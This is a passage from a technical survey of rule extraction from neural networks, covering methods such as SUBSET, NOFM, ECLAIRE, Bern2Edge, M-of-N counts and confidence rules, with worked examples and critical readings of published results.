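Thrun's validity-interval analysis, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues also describe, checks individual rules more precisely. It uses linear programming to propagate a rule's limits on the inputs through the network. If A and C are true, Q's output lies between 0.8 and 1, so 2Q is at least 1.6 and R fires whatever E is. The rule IF A ∧ C THEN R is therefore correct. If A is true and D is false, Q's output can be as low as 0.7, so the check rejects the rule IF A ∧ ¬D THEN R. Because the analysis computes its intervals from the actual weights, it recovers cases lost by using the single value of 0.5.

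Towell and Shavlik's experiments show how far SUBSET's rules can depart from real networks. They trained networks on two DNA problems, repeating tenfold cross-validation ten times. The promoter problem had 106 examples, half of them promoters. The splice-junction problem is to find the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. For this problem, they drew 1,000 examples from a set of 3,190.

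| Problem | Rules from SUBSET | Antecedents in total | Fidelity on training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 322 | 1,582 | 87% |
| Splice junctions | 364 | 1,072 | 86% |

On promoters, the rules matched 90% of the network's correct answers but only 24% of its mistakes. On splice junctions, they made significantly more errors on new examples than every other learning method in the comparison. To print a readable example, Towell and Shavlik limited the search so tightly that the promoter rules were wrong on about a quarter of the training examples. The search limits and the rounding of hidden activations could both explain why the rules didn't match the network more closely, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

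### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

If every neuron in a network outputs only 0 or 1, chaining the neurons' rules causes no error and can represent the network's Boolean function exactly. A decision diagram can express this function by testing one literal at a time, with each answer leading to another test or to a final "true" or "false". Different paths can lead to the same test, so the diagram can be much smaller than a tree or a list of rules.

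For P, the diagram only has to keep track of how much weight is still needed to reach 3:

| Test | Literal | Weight still needed | If the literal is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | go to 2 | go to 3 |
| 2 | B | 1 | true | go to 4 |
| 3 | B | 3 | go to 5 | false |
| 4 | C | 1 | true | go to 6 |
| 5 | C | 2 | go to 6 | false |
| 6 | ¬D | 1 | true | false |

Six tests are enough, compared with fifteen in a full tree. Test 6 is reached either when A is true and B and C are false, or when A is false and B and C are true. In both cases the sum of the weights is 1 short of the threshold, and only ¬D is left to test.

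In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020), Shi, Shih, Darwiche and colleagues compile individual neurons in this way and then combine the results into a representation of the whole network. They use ordered decision diagrams and a related type of circuit, the sentential decision diagram. The running time for one neuron depends on the number of inputs and the size of the weights. Each level needs at most one test per distinct partial sum, and small whole-number weights produce few distinct sums. P's weights add up to 5. Q's condition, rewritten with whole numbers and ¬D, is 23A + 9B + 12C + 11¬D ≥ 28. Its weights add up to 55, so the upper limit on the work is eleven times as high as P's.

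The extra precision doesn't change the result here. After tests that always lead to the same answers are merged, Q's diagram has the same six tests as P's, because the two neurons compute the same function. But a program that compiles Q may have to build many separate tests before it can merge them. Weights with four decimal places make this worse, since turning them into whole numbers means multiplying by 10,000. Rounding the weights first limits this work, but it may change the function the neuron computes. Håstad's lower bound also shows that some threshold functions can't be written with small whole-number weights.

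The diagram makes some questions about the network easy to answer. For example, we can work upwards from test 6 to find the share of input combinations on which P fires. The share is 1/2 at test 6, 3/4 at test 4, 1/4 at test 5, 7/8 at test 2, 1/8 at test 3, and 1/2 at test 1, or eight of the sixteen combinations. Similar calculations show how many inputs must change before the answer does. Shi and colleagues applied this to networks that classify images of handwritten digits, and found that two networks with very high accuracy differed greatly in robustness to such changes. Compilation uses every weight, but the resulting diagram is as qualitative as the four rules.

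### Rules fitted to recorded activations

For larger networks, several newer methods run examples through the network, record what the hidden neurons output, and learn rules from the recordings instead of searching the weights. These methods never read the weights, but researchers still call them decompositional because they use information from inside the network.

Burkhardt and colleagues extracted Boolean rules from networks whose hidden layers output only binary values. For each layer, their program searches for a formula with a fixed number of conjunctions, joined by "or", that reproduces the layer's recorded outputs from its inputs. It starts with a random formula and picks an example that the formula gets wrong. If the formula should have been true, the program removes literals from one conjunction. If it should have been false, the program adds a literal to a conjunction that wrongly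 applies. It repeats this until the formula fits or the search has to restart. Fixing the number of conjunctions limits the formula's size in advance, which the weight-based searches can't do.

They compared these layerwise formulas with formulas fitted only to the network's inputs and final answers. The comparison used 40 conjunctions and three collections of small images reduced to black and white dots. The layerwise formulas agreed with the network more often on all three collections, clearly for handwritten digits and clothing but only slightly for CIFAR10, a collection of photographs. The network was more accurate than either kind of formula. According to the paper's text, the network's lead over the layerwise formulas is insignificant on digits and clothing, but the accompanying table gives p-values of 0.00 for all three collections.

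ECLAIRE, which Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik introduced in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), applies the idea to networks with continuous activations. It treats each hidden layer separately, in three steps:

1. It learns rules that predict the network's answer from the layer's activations, such as IF h₃ > 0.6 ∧ h₇ ≤ 0.1 THEN class 1.
2. For each test in these rules, such as h₃ > 0.6, it marks the training examples on which the test holds and learns rules that predict this mark directly from the network's inputs.
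3. It substitutes the second set of rules into the first.

The result combines the rules from all layers. ECLAIRE learns the cutoffs for hidden neurons from the recordings instead of assuming that the neurons are on or off. It also goes directly from each layer to the inputs, whereas DeepRED, an earlier method, works back one layer at a time. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe ECLAIRE as a way to avoid the exponential running time that working layer by layer causes.

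### Bern2Edge: rules that contain weights

Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, go back to reading weights, but only those of the first hidden layer, and only in networks trained for the purpose. In place of a fixed activation function, each neuron has a polynomial whose shape is learned in training. The peaks, valleys and turning points of this curve, together with an evenly spaced grid, divide the neuron's range into intervals. A condition in a rule says that the weighted sum lies in one of these intervals. If P had such an activation, a condition might be:

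0.3 ≤ 2A + B + C − D − 1 ≤ 0.8

Bern2Edge combines conditions from different neurons and keeps the combinations that apply to enough training examples, most of them in one predicted class. It then drops the smaller weights from each condition and rounds the rest to 8-bit whole numbers. If several rules with different conclusions apply, it uses the one that performed best on the training data. A small decision tree handles inputs to which no rule applies. The weights of later layers affect the rules only through the network's predictions.

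On graded inputs, these are therefore oblique rules that preserve some of the weights' proportions, not Boolean rules like SUBSET's. Gamal El-Din and colleagues nevertheless compared them with earlier methods on the MAGIC telescope data, which have 19,020 examples, ten features and two classes. REM-D in the table below is a refinement of DeepRED.

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
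|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 5,143 ± 9,799 | 5.43 | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| REM-D | 3,617 ± 6,748 | 5.41 | 78.6% | 89.4% |
| ECLAIRE | 396 ± 75 | 3.82 | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Bern2Edge, low penalty for overlapping rules | 44 ± 4 | 1.86 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Bern2Edge, high penalty for overlapping rules | 24 ± 4 | 1.87 | 82.8% | 94.6% |

The spread for DeepRED and REM-D is so large that one of the five test runs probably produced most of the rules. The figures for the three older methods come from the ECLAIRE paper, not from a new run. Bern2Edge's fidelity figures also refer to a different network, because its rules describe one with polynomial activations that was trained to imitate the original. Its higher percentage therefore doesn't show that Bern2Edge would describe ECLAIRE's network better.

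The conditions aren't comparable either. An ECLAIRE condition compares one feature with a cutoff. In this experiment, a Bern2Edge condition sets limits on a weighted sum of up to three features, so a rule includes up to 5.6 features on average. Bern2Edge's rule set is still much smaller when measured by mentions of a feature, with about 250 in its 44 rules compared with about 1,500 in ECLAIRE's. However, a reader has to do arithmetic to apply Bern2Edge's rules.

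A second experiment used census data with 14 features to predict whether a person has a high income. For a network with 32 hidden neurons, 45 rules covered 85% of the test cases and were right on 87% of those. With the decision tree handling the rest, total accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 84.4% for the network. Keeping more than seven of the 14 weights in each condition did not improve accuracy.

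### NeuroRule: evolving rules from the answers alone

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, evolve rule sets to match a network's answers, without reading its weights or recording its hidden activations. (An older extraction method has the same name.) Their program starts with 100 rule sets and recombines and mutates the rules over 200 generations. Rule sets that agree with the network more often have a better chance of surviving, and a second version also favors rule sets with fewer conditions. The conditions compare features with cutoffs or with each other, and each rule adds a coefficient to the score of its class. These coefficients act as weights, but they come from the evolutionary search, not from the network's connections.

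The tests used three medical data sets and networks with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. In one setting, Kodavanti and colleagues trained on cases whose values lay in the middle 80% of the range and held back the extreme ones. For breast cancer, rewarding brevity reduced the average rule set from 38.6 conditions to 1.5.

| Breast cancer, middle 80% for training | Network | NeuroRule, agreement only | NeuroRule, agreement and brevity |
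|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new cases from the middle | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy on extreme cases | 75.9% | 90.9% | 92.5% |

The rules' higher accuracy on extreme cases is useful for classification, but it means they describe the network less faithfully. Kodavanti and colleagues' program optimises the rules' agreement with the network, but they don't report this agreement, known as fidelity. It can be partly worked out from the accuracies. The network was right on every new case from the middle, so the rules agreed with it on the 94.7% of those cases that they got right. On the extreme cases, the short rules were right 16.6 percentage points more often than the network, so they disagreed with it on at least 16.6% of cases and their fidelity was at most 83.4%.

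The program can also work without the original data by sending random inputs to the network. For breast cancer, with the middle 95% of cases used for training, this lowered accuracy on new cases in that range from 89.9% to 82.4%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network draws inaccurate boundaries where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduce them.

### Rules for attention features in transformers

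Language models pose a different problem because their inputs are sequences of words or word fragments, called tokens, and individual neurons often have no clear meaning. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), by Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, therefore extracts rules for features, which are patterns of activation that a second network has learned to pick out. It studies the features of attention layers, the parts of a transformer that let each token draw on information from earlier ones. Unlike ECLAIRE and NeuroRule, the method uses the weights, deriving the rules from how an attention layer links its input features to its output features.

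In the simplest rules, an earlier token and a later one together activate a feature. In one example, the name of a Canadian city followed by "speaks" makes "English" more likely as the next word. An absence rule covers exceptions, so "English" does not become more likely if the city is Montreal. A third kind of rule depends on whether a word occurs more than a certain number of times, or more often than another word.

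They applied the method to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. About 100 rules of the simplest kind described most features well, but more than a quarter of the features in the first layer also involved absence rules. Features are usually interpreted by looking at texts that activate them, but absence rules are hard to find this way because the word that matters is missing from those texts. In the weights, that word appears as a negative contribution, much like D in neuron P. But a rule for an attention feature only makes some next words more or less likely, whereas a SUBSET condition is meant to determine the neuron's output whatever the other inputs are.

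## M-of-N rules, which reduce weights to a count

An M-of-N rule holds when at least M of its N listed literals are true. The rule is a conjunction if M equals N and a disjunction if M is 1. Odense and Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, point out that every such rule is a simple neuron in which each listed literal has a weight of 1, every other input has a weight of 0, and the threshold is M.

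A count therefore suits a neuron whose weights are similar, because its output depends on how many inputs are true, not on which ones. For the neuron with 20 equally weighted inputs in the previous section, the single rule "at least 10 of these 20 literals are true" replaces the 184,756 conjunctions.

### Towell and Shavlik's algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules SUBSET found often amounted to counts, so they designed NOFM, an algorithm that searches for counts directly. It assumes that inputs fall into groups whose members are equally important and interchangeable. Ordinary training doesn't produce equal weights, so the algorithm has to create the groups first. Their example is a neuron with a threshold of 10.9 and seven inputs, of which three "heavy" ones have weights near 6 and four "light" ones have weights near 1.

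1. Cluster the weights. The algorithm groups similar weights until no two clusters are closer than a set distance, 0.25 in their experiments. The example ends up with one heavy and one light cluster.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its cluster, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Drop clusters that cannot matter. The four light inputs contribute at most 4.4. Together with one heavy input they reach 10.5, which is still too little, and two heavy inputs reach 12.2 without them. The light cluster never changes the answer, so it goes.
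4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases. The rules will treat every neuron as exactly on or off, and the thresholds have to fit this assumption.
5. Write the rule. The neuron fires if 6.1 times the number of true heavy inputs exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify. One heavy input gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs", with no weights left.

In step 3, the weights alone are often not enough to determine whether a cluster matters, so the algorithm goes through the training examples and drops any cluster that no example needs for a correct classification. In step 6, if several combinations of clusters can exceed the threshold, the algorithm leaves the rule as a weighted sum.

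Grouping avoids SUBSET's search through sets of individual inputs, but it suits only some networks. NOFM assumes that hidden neurons are nearly always on or off, and that training has not changed what each one stands for, so names such as "minus-35" still apply. Towell and Shavlik found that both assumptions held in trained KBANN networks, whose initial weights come from rules. The assumptions do not hold in networks that start with random weights.

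### Neuron P as a count

With ¬D in place of D, neuron P fires when 2A + B + C + ¬D ≥ 3. The weight of A is 1 away from the others, so at a distance of 0.25 it stays in its own cluster. B, C and ¬D already have equal weights, and averaging changes nothing. The resulting rule is exact if A may count twice:

at least 3 of (A, A, B, C, ¬D)

Towell and Shavlik's simplification does not list a literal twice. It would find two combinations that suffice, either A with at least one of the other three literals or those three without A, and would leave the rule as a weighted sum.

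Neuron Q gives the same count. Its weights for A, B, C and ¬D are 2.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.1, and it activates when the weights of the true conditions sum to more than 2.7. If B, C and ¬D share a cluster, each takes their average weight of about 1.07. A with any one of them then reaches 3.37, and all three without A reach 3.2, while A alone and any two of the others fall short. Without clustering, Q's weights could still become a count if each were multiplied by 10 and each condition were listed that many times, but the rule would be "at least 28 of 55", with A listed 23 times.

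A larger clustering distance would put all four literals of P into one cluster with an average weight of 1.25. With P's original bias, the sum has to exceed 2, so two literals are enough and the rule is 2-of-4. If retraining raises the threshold above 2.5, the rule becomes 3-of-4. Both are wrong on three of the sixteen inputs:

| Rule over A, B, C, ¬D | Inputs on which it differs from P | Fidelity |
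|---|---|---|
| 2-of-4 | True when exactly two of B, C and ¬D hold without A, but P does not fire | 13/16 = 81.25% |
| 3-of-4 | False when A and exactly one other literal hold, but P fires | 13/16 = 81.25% |

The rule "A" alone does better, with a fidelity of 87.5%. No M-of-N rule that lists each literal only once can beat it. Adding B, C and ¬D makes the rule worse because the count then gives them the same importance as A.

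A faster method by Odense finds an M-of-N rule without clustering by distance. It averages the weights of the literals in a confidence rule, then sets M to the smallest number of average weights whose sum outweighs the worst case. For P, the bias and a true D give a worst case of −2. Two average weights sum to 2.5, so the method returns 2-of-4. Odense notes that the true literals may be the ones with the smallest weights, and that the method could check for this with little extra computation. For P, the check would change the rule to 3-of-4.

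He tested the method on twelve small restricted Boltzmann machines, networks with one visible and one hidden layer whose neurons switch on at random, with probabilities that depend on their weighted sums. Each network had learned a simple logical function such as "and" or exclusive or. When the rule for each hidden neuron was a single conjunction, rule and neuron disagreed 26% of the time on average. With counts, they disagreed 13% of the time. A much slower search that built counts one literal at a time reduced this to 11%. No rule could have eliminated the disagreement, because the neurons behave randomly and the rules don't.

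### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested NOFM on the promoter and splice-junction problems. The starting rules for splice junctions classified 61% of the examples correctly, somewhat more than those for promoters. After writing both sets of rules into KBANN networks, they ran tenfold cross-validation eleven times. In each round they trained on eight tenths of the examples, used one tenth to decide when to stop, and tested on the last tenth. They also shrank all weights slightly at each training step, which makes networks easier to interpret.

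They compared NOFM's rules with the networks, with SUBSET's rules and, on promoters, with those of EITHER, a program that revises the starting rules without using a network. NOFM's promoter rules made slightly more errors than EITHER's on the training examples, but fewer than EITHER's and SUBSET's on new examples. The advantage over SUBSET was statistically significant on both problems, at 99.5% confidence.

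The promoter network's roughly 3,000 connections were reduced to nine rules. Under the top rule, a promoter needs both a minus-35 and a minus-10 region. The starting rules had also required a certain DNA conformation, but the trained network did not use it. EITHER also dropped the conformation rules, so Towell and Shavlik concluded that the data did not support them.

Only one of the other eight rules is a pure count. It recognises a minus-10 region if at least two of three bases match and none of the three positions holds a forbidden base. Three rules are plain conjunctions, and four are still weighted sums. One of these adds 4 for each match with a first group of bases, 1.5 for each match with a second and 0.5 for each match with a third, then subtracts 1.5 for each match with a fourth. The total must exceed 10. NOFM has reduced the number of different weights in this rule but has not eliminated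 weights altogether. Towell and Shavlik call the rule set "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the network, and note that biologists use a similar notation, the weight matrix.

The rules equalled or outperformed the networks on new examples, which Towell and Shavlik considered perhaps their most significant result. They attribute it to overfitting by the networks, which had also learned accidental features of their training examples. For instance, if three bases have weights of 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, the differences may be due only to chance, and averaging removes them.

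Two observations support the idea that the rules overfitted less than the networks. First, the rules' results on training and new examples differed less than the networks' did. Second, the rules had been significantly better than the networks on both problems in earlier tests, but when Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting, the difference was no longer significant on either problem. The networks had improved on new examples, while the rules stayed about the same.

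Another possible reason is that NOFM uses the correct answers again. It decides whether to drop a cluster by checking whether the examples are still classified correctly, rather than whether the rule still agrees with the network. If the retraining of the biases also uses the correct answers, as ordinary training does, the rules are fitted to the data a second time. Comparing the rules' accuracy with the network's does not separate this effect from that of averaging. Reusing the answers also makes the rules' accuracy a less reliable measure of what the weights contain, because some of that accuracy may come from the examples.

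### Counts for the neurons of deep networks

Odense and Garcez tried to find M-of-N rules for neurons in deep networks that learn to recognise images without being given any rules at the start. Many were convolutional neurons, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. The method describes each neuron separately, in terms of the neurons that feed into it.

**Splitting the activations.** The method first chooses a cutoff for each neuron that turns its output into true or false. It picks the cutoff that leaves the least uncertainty about the network's answer, measured by entropy. Entropy is 0 bits if all examples in a group have the same answer and 1 bit if two answers are equally common. Suppose hidden neuron P outputs 0.8, 0.4 and 0 on three examples, for which the network answers yes, yes and no. The cutoff "at least 0.4" separates the answers completely. The cutoff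 "at least 0.8" leaves a yes and a no in the lower group, for an average entropy of 2/3 bit over the three examples, so the method chooses 0.4.

Each input of the neuron then gets its own cutoff, chosen to give the most information about whether the neuron is true. An input with a negative weight becomes a negated literal. An input may get a different cutoff for each neuron it feeds into, so the rules for one layer don't connect directly to the rules for the next.

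**Scoring a rule.** The error of a rule is the share of examples on which it disagrees with its neuron. Its complexity depends on its length when written out as conjunctions. There are "N choose M" ways to pick M literals out of N, and each gives a conjunction of M literals, so:

complexity = log(M × (N choose M)) / log(the largest such length for this number of inputs)

The best rule has the lowest value of error + β × complexity, where β sets how much complexity counts. For P's four inputs, the largest length is 12. Both 2-of-4 and 3-of-4 have this length, so each has a complexity of 1, and each has an error of 3/16. The rule "A" has a complexity of 0 and an error of 2/16, and it has the lowest value at any positive β.

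The method searches for a rule by sorting the literals by the size of their weights, largest first, and checking every M-of-N rule that uses the first N of them. For a neuron with 128 inputs, this leaves about 8,000 candidates, which a cluster of computers can check in parallel. Odense proved that if the inputs are true or false and all combinations are equally likely, the most accurate M-of-N rule is always among the candidates. The guarantee fails if inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. Two heavily weighted pixels may then provide nearly the same information, so a pixel with a smaller weight would add more to the rule than the second of them.

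One of Odense's examples is a first-layer neuron in a network that classifies small images of clothing. The neuron receives a patch of 25 pixels. Raising β produces four rules in turn:

| Rule | Error | Complexity | Best when β is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 6.1% | 0.227 | 0 to 0.18 |
| 2-of-4 | 7.7% | 0.138 | 0.18 to 0.59 |
| 2-of-3 | 10.0% | 0.099 | 0.59 to 2.3 |
| 1-of-1 | 33.0% | 0 | above 2.3 |

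Even the most accurate rule ignores 19 of the 25 weights. The error rises slowly as the number of literals falls, then jumps when only one is left, so 2-of-3 or 2-of-4 would be a natural compromise.

A search restricted to counts might miss better rules of another form. To check, Odense and Garcez compared their method with CORELS, a program that finds provably optimal lists of rules, on networks small enough for CORELS to handle. At similar complexity, CORELS's rules agreed with the first layer of a network for rating cars 93.4% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the counts. In the second layer the figures were 99.05% and 98.4%. Odense and Garcez call the counts only marginally worse, although in the first layer the counts made almost 50% more errors (9.7% against 6.6%). On a promoter network with 25 hidden neurons, CORELS ran out of memory, while the search for counts took 700 seconds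 and reached 89%. The same comparison is impossible on the larger networks, where correlated inputs may matter more.

### Why inner layers resisted and output layers did not

The main experiment used three networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 neurons and a softmax layer, which turns its sums into one probability per digit. Two differed only in the activation function of their convolutional layers. One used ReLU and the other tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The third was an autoencoder, whose first three layers learned to reconstruct images without labels before the softmax layer learned to classify them.

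Odense and Garcez extracted rules from each layer at many values of β and plotted error against complexity. In the ReLU network, the error rose gradually as the rules became simpler. In the tanh network, the error didn't rise until the rules were much simpler, and then it rose steeply. The lowest possible error was about the same in both. The layer of 128 neurons was much harder to describe than the convolutional layers before it, and even its most complex rules left a substantial error.

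Odense and Garcez suspect that this layer has many inputs that are each too weak to include in a rule but have a large combined effect. A count handles this badly. Suppose a neuron has one input with a weight of 5 and a hundred with a weight of 0.1. A rule that leaves out the small inputs will often be wrong, because together they can contribute up to 10, but a rule that includes them counts the large input as one of 101 equal inputs. Tanh may help because it levels off, which could leave fewer inputs that matter only slightly.

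An error of a few percent per neuron can be too high. At medium complexity, the autoencoder's rules had an error of 6.1% in one comparison. If eight neurons each had such a rule and the errors were independent, all eight rules would be right on only about 60% of images. This is why Odense and Garcez gave each layer's rules the network's actual activations instead of the output of the previous layer's rules. They therefore measured each layer by itself, and their results overstate how well the rules would describe the whole network.

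The softmax layer gave a very different result in the ReLU and tanh networks. Rules that used as few as 3 of its 128 inputs often agreed with the output neuron more than 99% of the time. Odense repeated the test on more networks, both without a penalty for complexity and with a small one:

| Network's task | Agreement, β = 0 | Complexity | Agreement, β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 40 people | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
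| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothing | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |
| Car ratings | 99.9% | 0.18 | 99.7% | 0 |
| Promoters | 99.1% | 0.9 | 96.4% | 0.06 |
| Protein location in *E. coli* | 96.8% | 0.145 | 96.5% | 0.06 |

With 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.7 corresponds roughly to a 45-of-90 rule, and 0.06 to a 3-of-9 rule. For digits, the small penalty therefore removed most of the literals and lowered agreement by less than one percentage point. (The text of the 2020 paper gives an average error of 0.013% for digits, but the 98.7% in its table implies about 1.3%.) In the face network, a 3-of-5 rule over 256 inputs matched the output for one person on every image. The test used the entire collection of faces, so it does not show how well the rule would work on new photographs.

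High agreement is also easier to reach for an output that is rarely true. If the output for a digit counts as true only when the network classifies the image as that digit, a rule that always gives "false" is right on about 90% of images. With 40 faces, it is right on about 97.5%. The extracted rules still remove most of the remaining errors, but for a hidden neuron that is true half the time, an always-false rule would be right only 50% of the time. Part of the difference in agreement between the layers may therefore come from how agreement is measured.

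A softmax layer isn't always easy to describe. Odense and Garcez found no accurate rules of any complexity for the autoencoder's softmax layer, although their abstract lists autoencoders among the networks where this layer is explainable. The architecture was the same, so the difference must come from how the network was trained. Odense also found no clear link between a layer's depth and how well counts described it.

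Odense then tried replacing individual neurons with principal components, which are weighted combinations of neurons that capture most of the variation in a layer. This made the autoencoder's softmax layer much easier to describe, but made the other networks' softmax layers nearly impossible to describe. Whether a layer has a short rule thus depends partly on what the literals stand for. Odense calls the test inconclusive and leaves open whether inner layers could be described by using combinations of neurons, several cutoffs per neuron or a better search.

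The rules for the softmax layer can also disagree with the network on unusual images. Odense and Garcez slightly altered 1,000 images of digits so that the network misclassified all of them. Replacing the softmax layer with the most complex rules corrected 376 of these errors, while the simplest rules corrected 192. Each correction is a disagreement with the network, so the fidelity of the most complex rules on these images was at most 62.4%, far below their fidelity on ordinary images. The alterations targeted the original network, so they don't show how well the rules would withstand an attack designed for them.

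### A later return to short conjunctions

Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, call the layerwise search for counts theoretically sound but warn that it can become inefficient for large networks. For VGG-16, a widely used image network, they instead turn each kernel, or pattern detector, in the last convolutional layer into a literal that is true if the kernel's total activation is above its average on the training images. They then train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these literals, and each path through the tree becomes a conjunction. This method does not use the weights of the layers between the last convolutional layer and the output.

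Conjunctions of at most three literals were enough for a good approximation. On a task of telling male from female faces, the rules agreed with the network on 91.1% of images. The rules were right on 87.3%, compared with 93.0% for the network. With only two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If all three figures refer to the same images, the network alone was therefore right on about 7.3% of images, and the rules alone on about 1.6%.

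This supports the idea that the later layers of an image network are a good place to look for short rules. It does not test the finding about inner layers, because Ngan and colleagues did not try to describe hidden neurons in terms of the previous layer. They also trained their networks to make each class depend on a small number of kernels, which may have made the networks easier to describe than ordinary ones.

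## Rules labelled with a confidence or a penalty

M-of-N rules do not record how large the weights were. Confidence rules include a strength computed from the weights, and each formula in penalty logic has a penalty for violating it. Researchers developed both for networks with symmetric connections, whose states can all be ranked by a single quantity, the energy.

### Symmetric networks and energy

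In a symmetric network, the weight between two neurons is the same in both directions. Here each neuron is either on (1) or off (0). The energy of a state is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − Σ bᵢxᵢ

The first sum runs over all connected pairs of neurons, and the second over all neurons and their biases. When two connected neurons are both on, a positive weight between them lowers the energy and a negative weight raises it.

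A Hopfield network is a symmetric network whose neurons update one at a time with a step function. Switching a neuron on changes the energy by minus its weighted sum, including the bias. A neuron switches on only if this sum is zero or positive, and off only if the sum is negative, so no update can raise the energy. The network eventually settles in a state where no neuron changes.

Odense tested his counts on restricted Boltzmann machines, whose neurons switch randomly. These machines have the same energy function, but their connections run only between visible and hidden neurons. The probability of a state is proportional to e^(−E/τ), where E is the state's energy and the temperature τ sets the amount of randomness, so low-energy states are the most likely.

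Neuron P can serve as a hidden neuron h in such a machine, with A, B, C and D as the visible neurons. The energy is then −h × (2A + B + C − D − 1), where the expression in brackets is P's usual sum. This changes the neuron, because h can only be on or off, whereas P can output values such as 0.4.

### Computing a confidence rule

Tran and d'Avila Garcez extract one rule from each hidden neuron of a restricted Boltzmann machine. An example is 1.5 : h ↔ x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃, which associates h with x₁ true, x₂ false and x₃ true, at a confidence of 1.5. To find such a rule, their method replaces each weight wᵢ with c × sᵢ. The confidence c is the same for all inputs of the neuron, and sᵢ is 1 if the input appears in the rule, −1 if its negation does, and 0 if neither does. The method looks for the values that minimise the squared error, which Tran and d'Avila Garcez call information loss:

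loss = Σ (wᵢ − c·sᵢ)²

With the signs sᵢ fixed, setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives Σ (wᵢ − c·sᵢ)sᵢ = 0, so c = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ². The denominator counts the inputs that the rule keeps. If the sign of each kept input matches its weight, wᵢsᵢ is the absolute value of that weight, so the best c is the mean absolute weight of the kept inputs.

Suppose c is fixed. Keeping an input with the right sign adds (|w| − c)² to the loss, and dropping it adds w². Keeping it with the wrong sign would add (|w| + c)², which is always worse. Dropping the input is at least as good as keeping it when |w| is at most c/2, because then c² ≥ 2c|w|.

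The algorithm starts with all inputs and alternates between these two steps until c stops changing. P's mean absolute weight, again excluding the bias, is 1.25, so the cutoff is 0.625. All four weights exceed the cutoff in absolute value, so the algorithm keeps every input and stops.

The result is 1.25 : h ↔ A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ ¬D. The loss is 0.75² for A plus 0.25² for each of the other three inputs, or 0.75 in total. The rule keeps the signs of the weights but not the fact that A's weight is twice the size of the others. A neuron with weights of 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 and −1.25 would give the same rule with no loss. Neuron Q gives the same literals with a confidence of 1.375 and a loss of about 1.19. The confidence therefore distinguishes P from Q, which neither the Boolean rules nor the counts could do.

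If P had a fifth input, E, with a weight of 0.3, the first mean would be 5.3/5 = 1.06 and the cutoff 0.53. The algorithm would drop E, recompute c as 1.25 and stop, with the same rule as before.

The algorithm checks each weight once per pass, so it avoids the search through combinations that makes SUBSET slow. But it does not always find the smallest loss. For a neuron with weights of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the mean is 1.8 and the cutoff is 0.9. The four small weights lower the mean so much that they exceed the cutoff, so the algorithm keeps all five inputs, at a loss of 12.8. A rule with only the first input would have a confidence of 5 and a loss of 4.

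To use a rule, one adds the values of its positive literals, subtracts the values of its negated ones and multiplies the result by the confidence c. A missing value counts as the middle of its range. For the rule with confidence 1.5 above, if x₁ and x₃ are 1 and x₂ is unknown, h gets 1.5 × (1 − 0.5 + 1) = 2.25. P's rule gives 1.25 for A alone and for B alone, although their weighted inputs to P are 2 and 1. No threshold on the rule's value can therefore reproduce P's outputs, which are 1 for A alone and 0 for B alone.

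A single rule may be crude, but a layer has many rules. Tran and d'Avila Garcez trained a machine with ten hidden neurons on the exclusive-or truth table, in which x₃ is the result for x₁ and x₂. Nine of the ten extracted rules describe a correct row of the table, with confidences from 1.340 to 7.355. The tenth describes a wrong row (x₂ true, x₁ and x₃ false) and has a confidence of only 0.158. Here the confidences help to distinguish the useful rules from the useless one. Because the machine treats all three variables alike, one can also use the same rules to infer x₁ from x₂ and x₃.

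### Rules as features and rules as a replacement

Tran and d'Avila Garcez tested the rules in two ways, with very different results. In one test, they trained a machine with 500 hidden neurons on images, then trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on the states of those neurons. They trained a second support vector machine on the values that the extracted rules gave for the same neurons. The table shows average accuracy on new images over ten runs.

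| Images | Features from the network | Features from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (TiCC) | 94.851% | 94.711% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.553% | 98.530% |
| Faces (Yale) | 95.00% | 94.33% |

On MNIST the difference is about two images in 10,000. The rules also need much less memory. Tran and d'Avila Garcez calculate one bit per literal, compared with 64 bits per weight, although a rule must also record which inputs it leaves out. The comparison doesn't include a score for a classifier trained on the raw pixels, so it does not show how much either set of features contributes.

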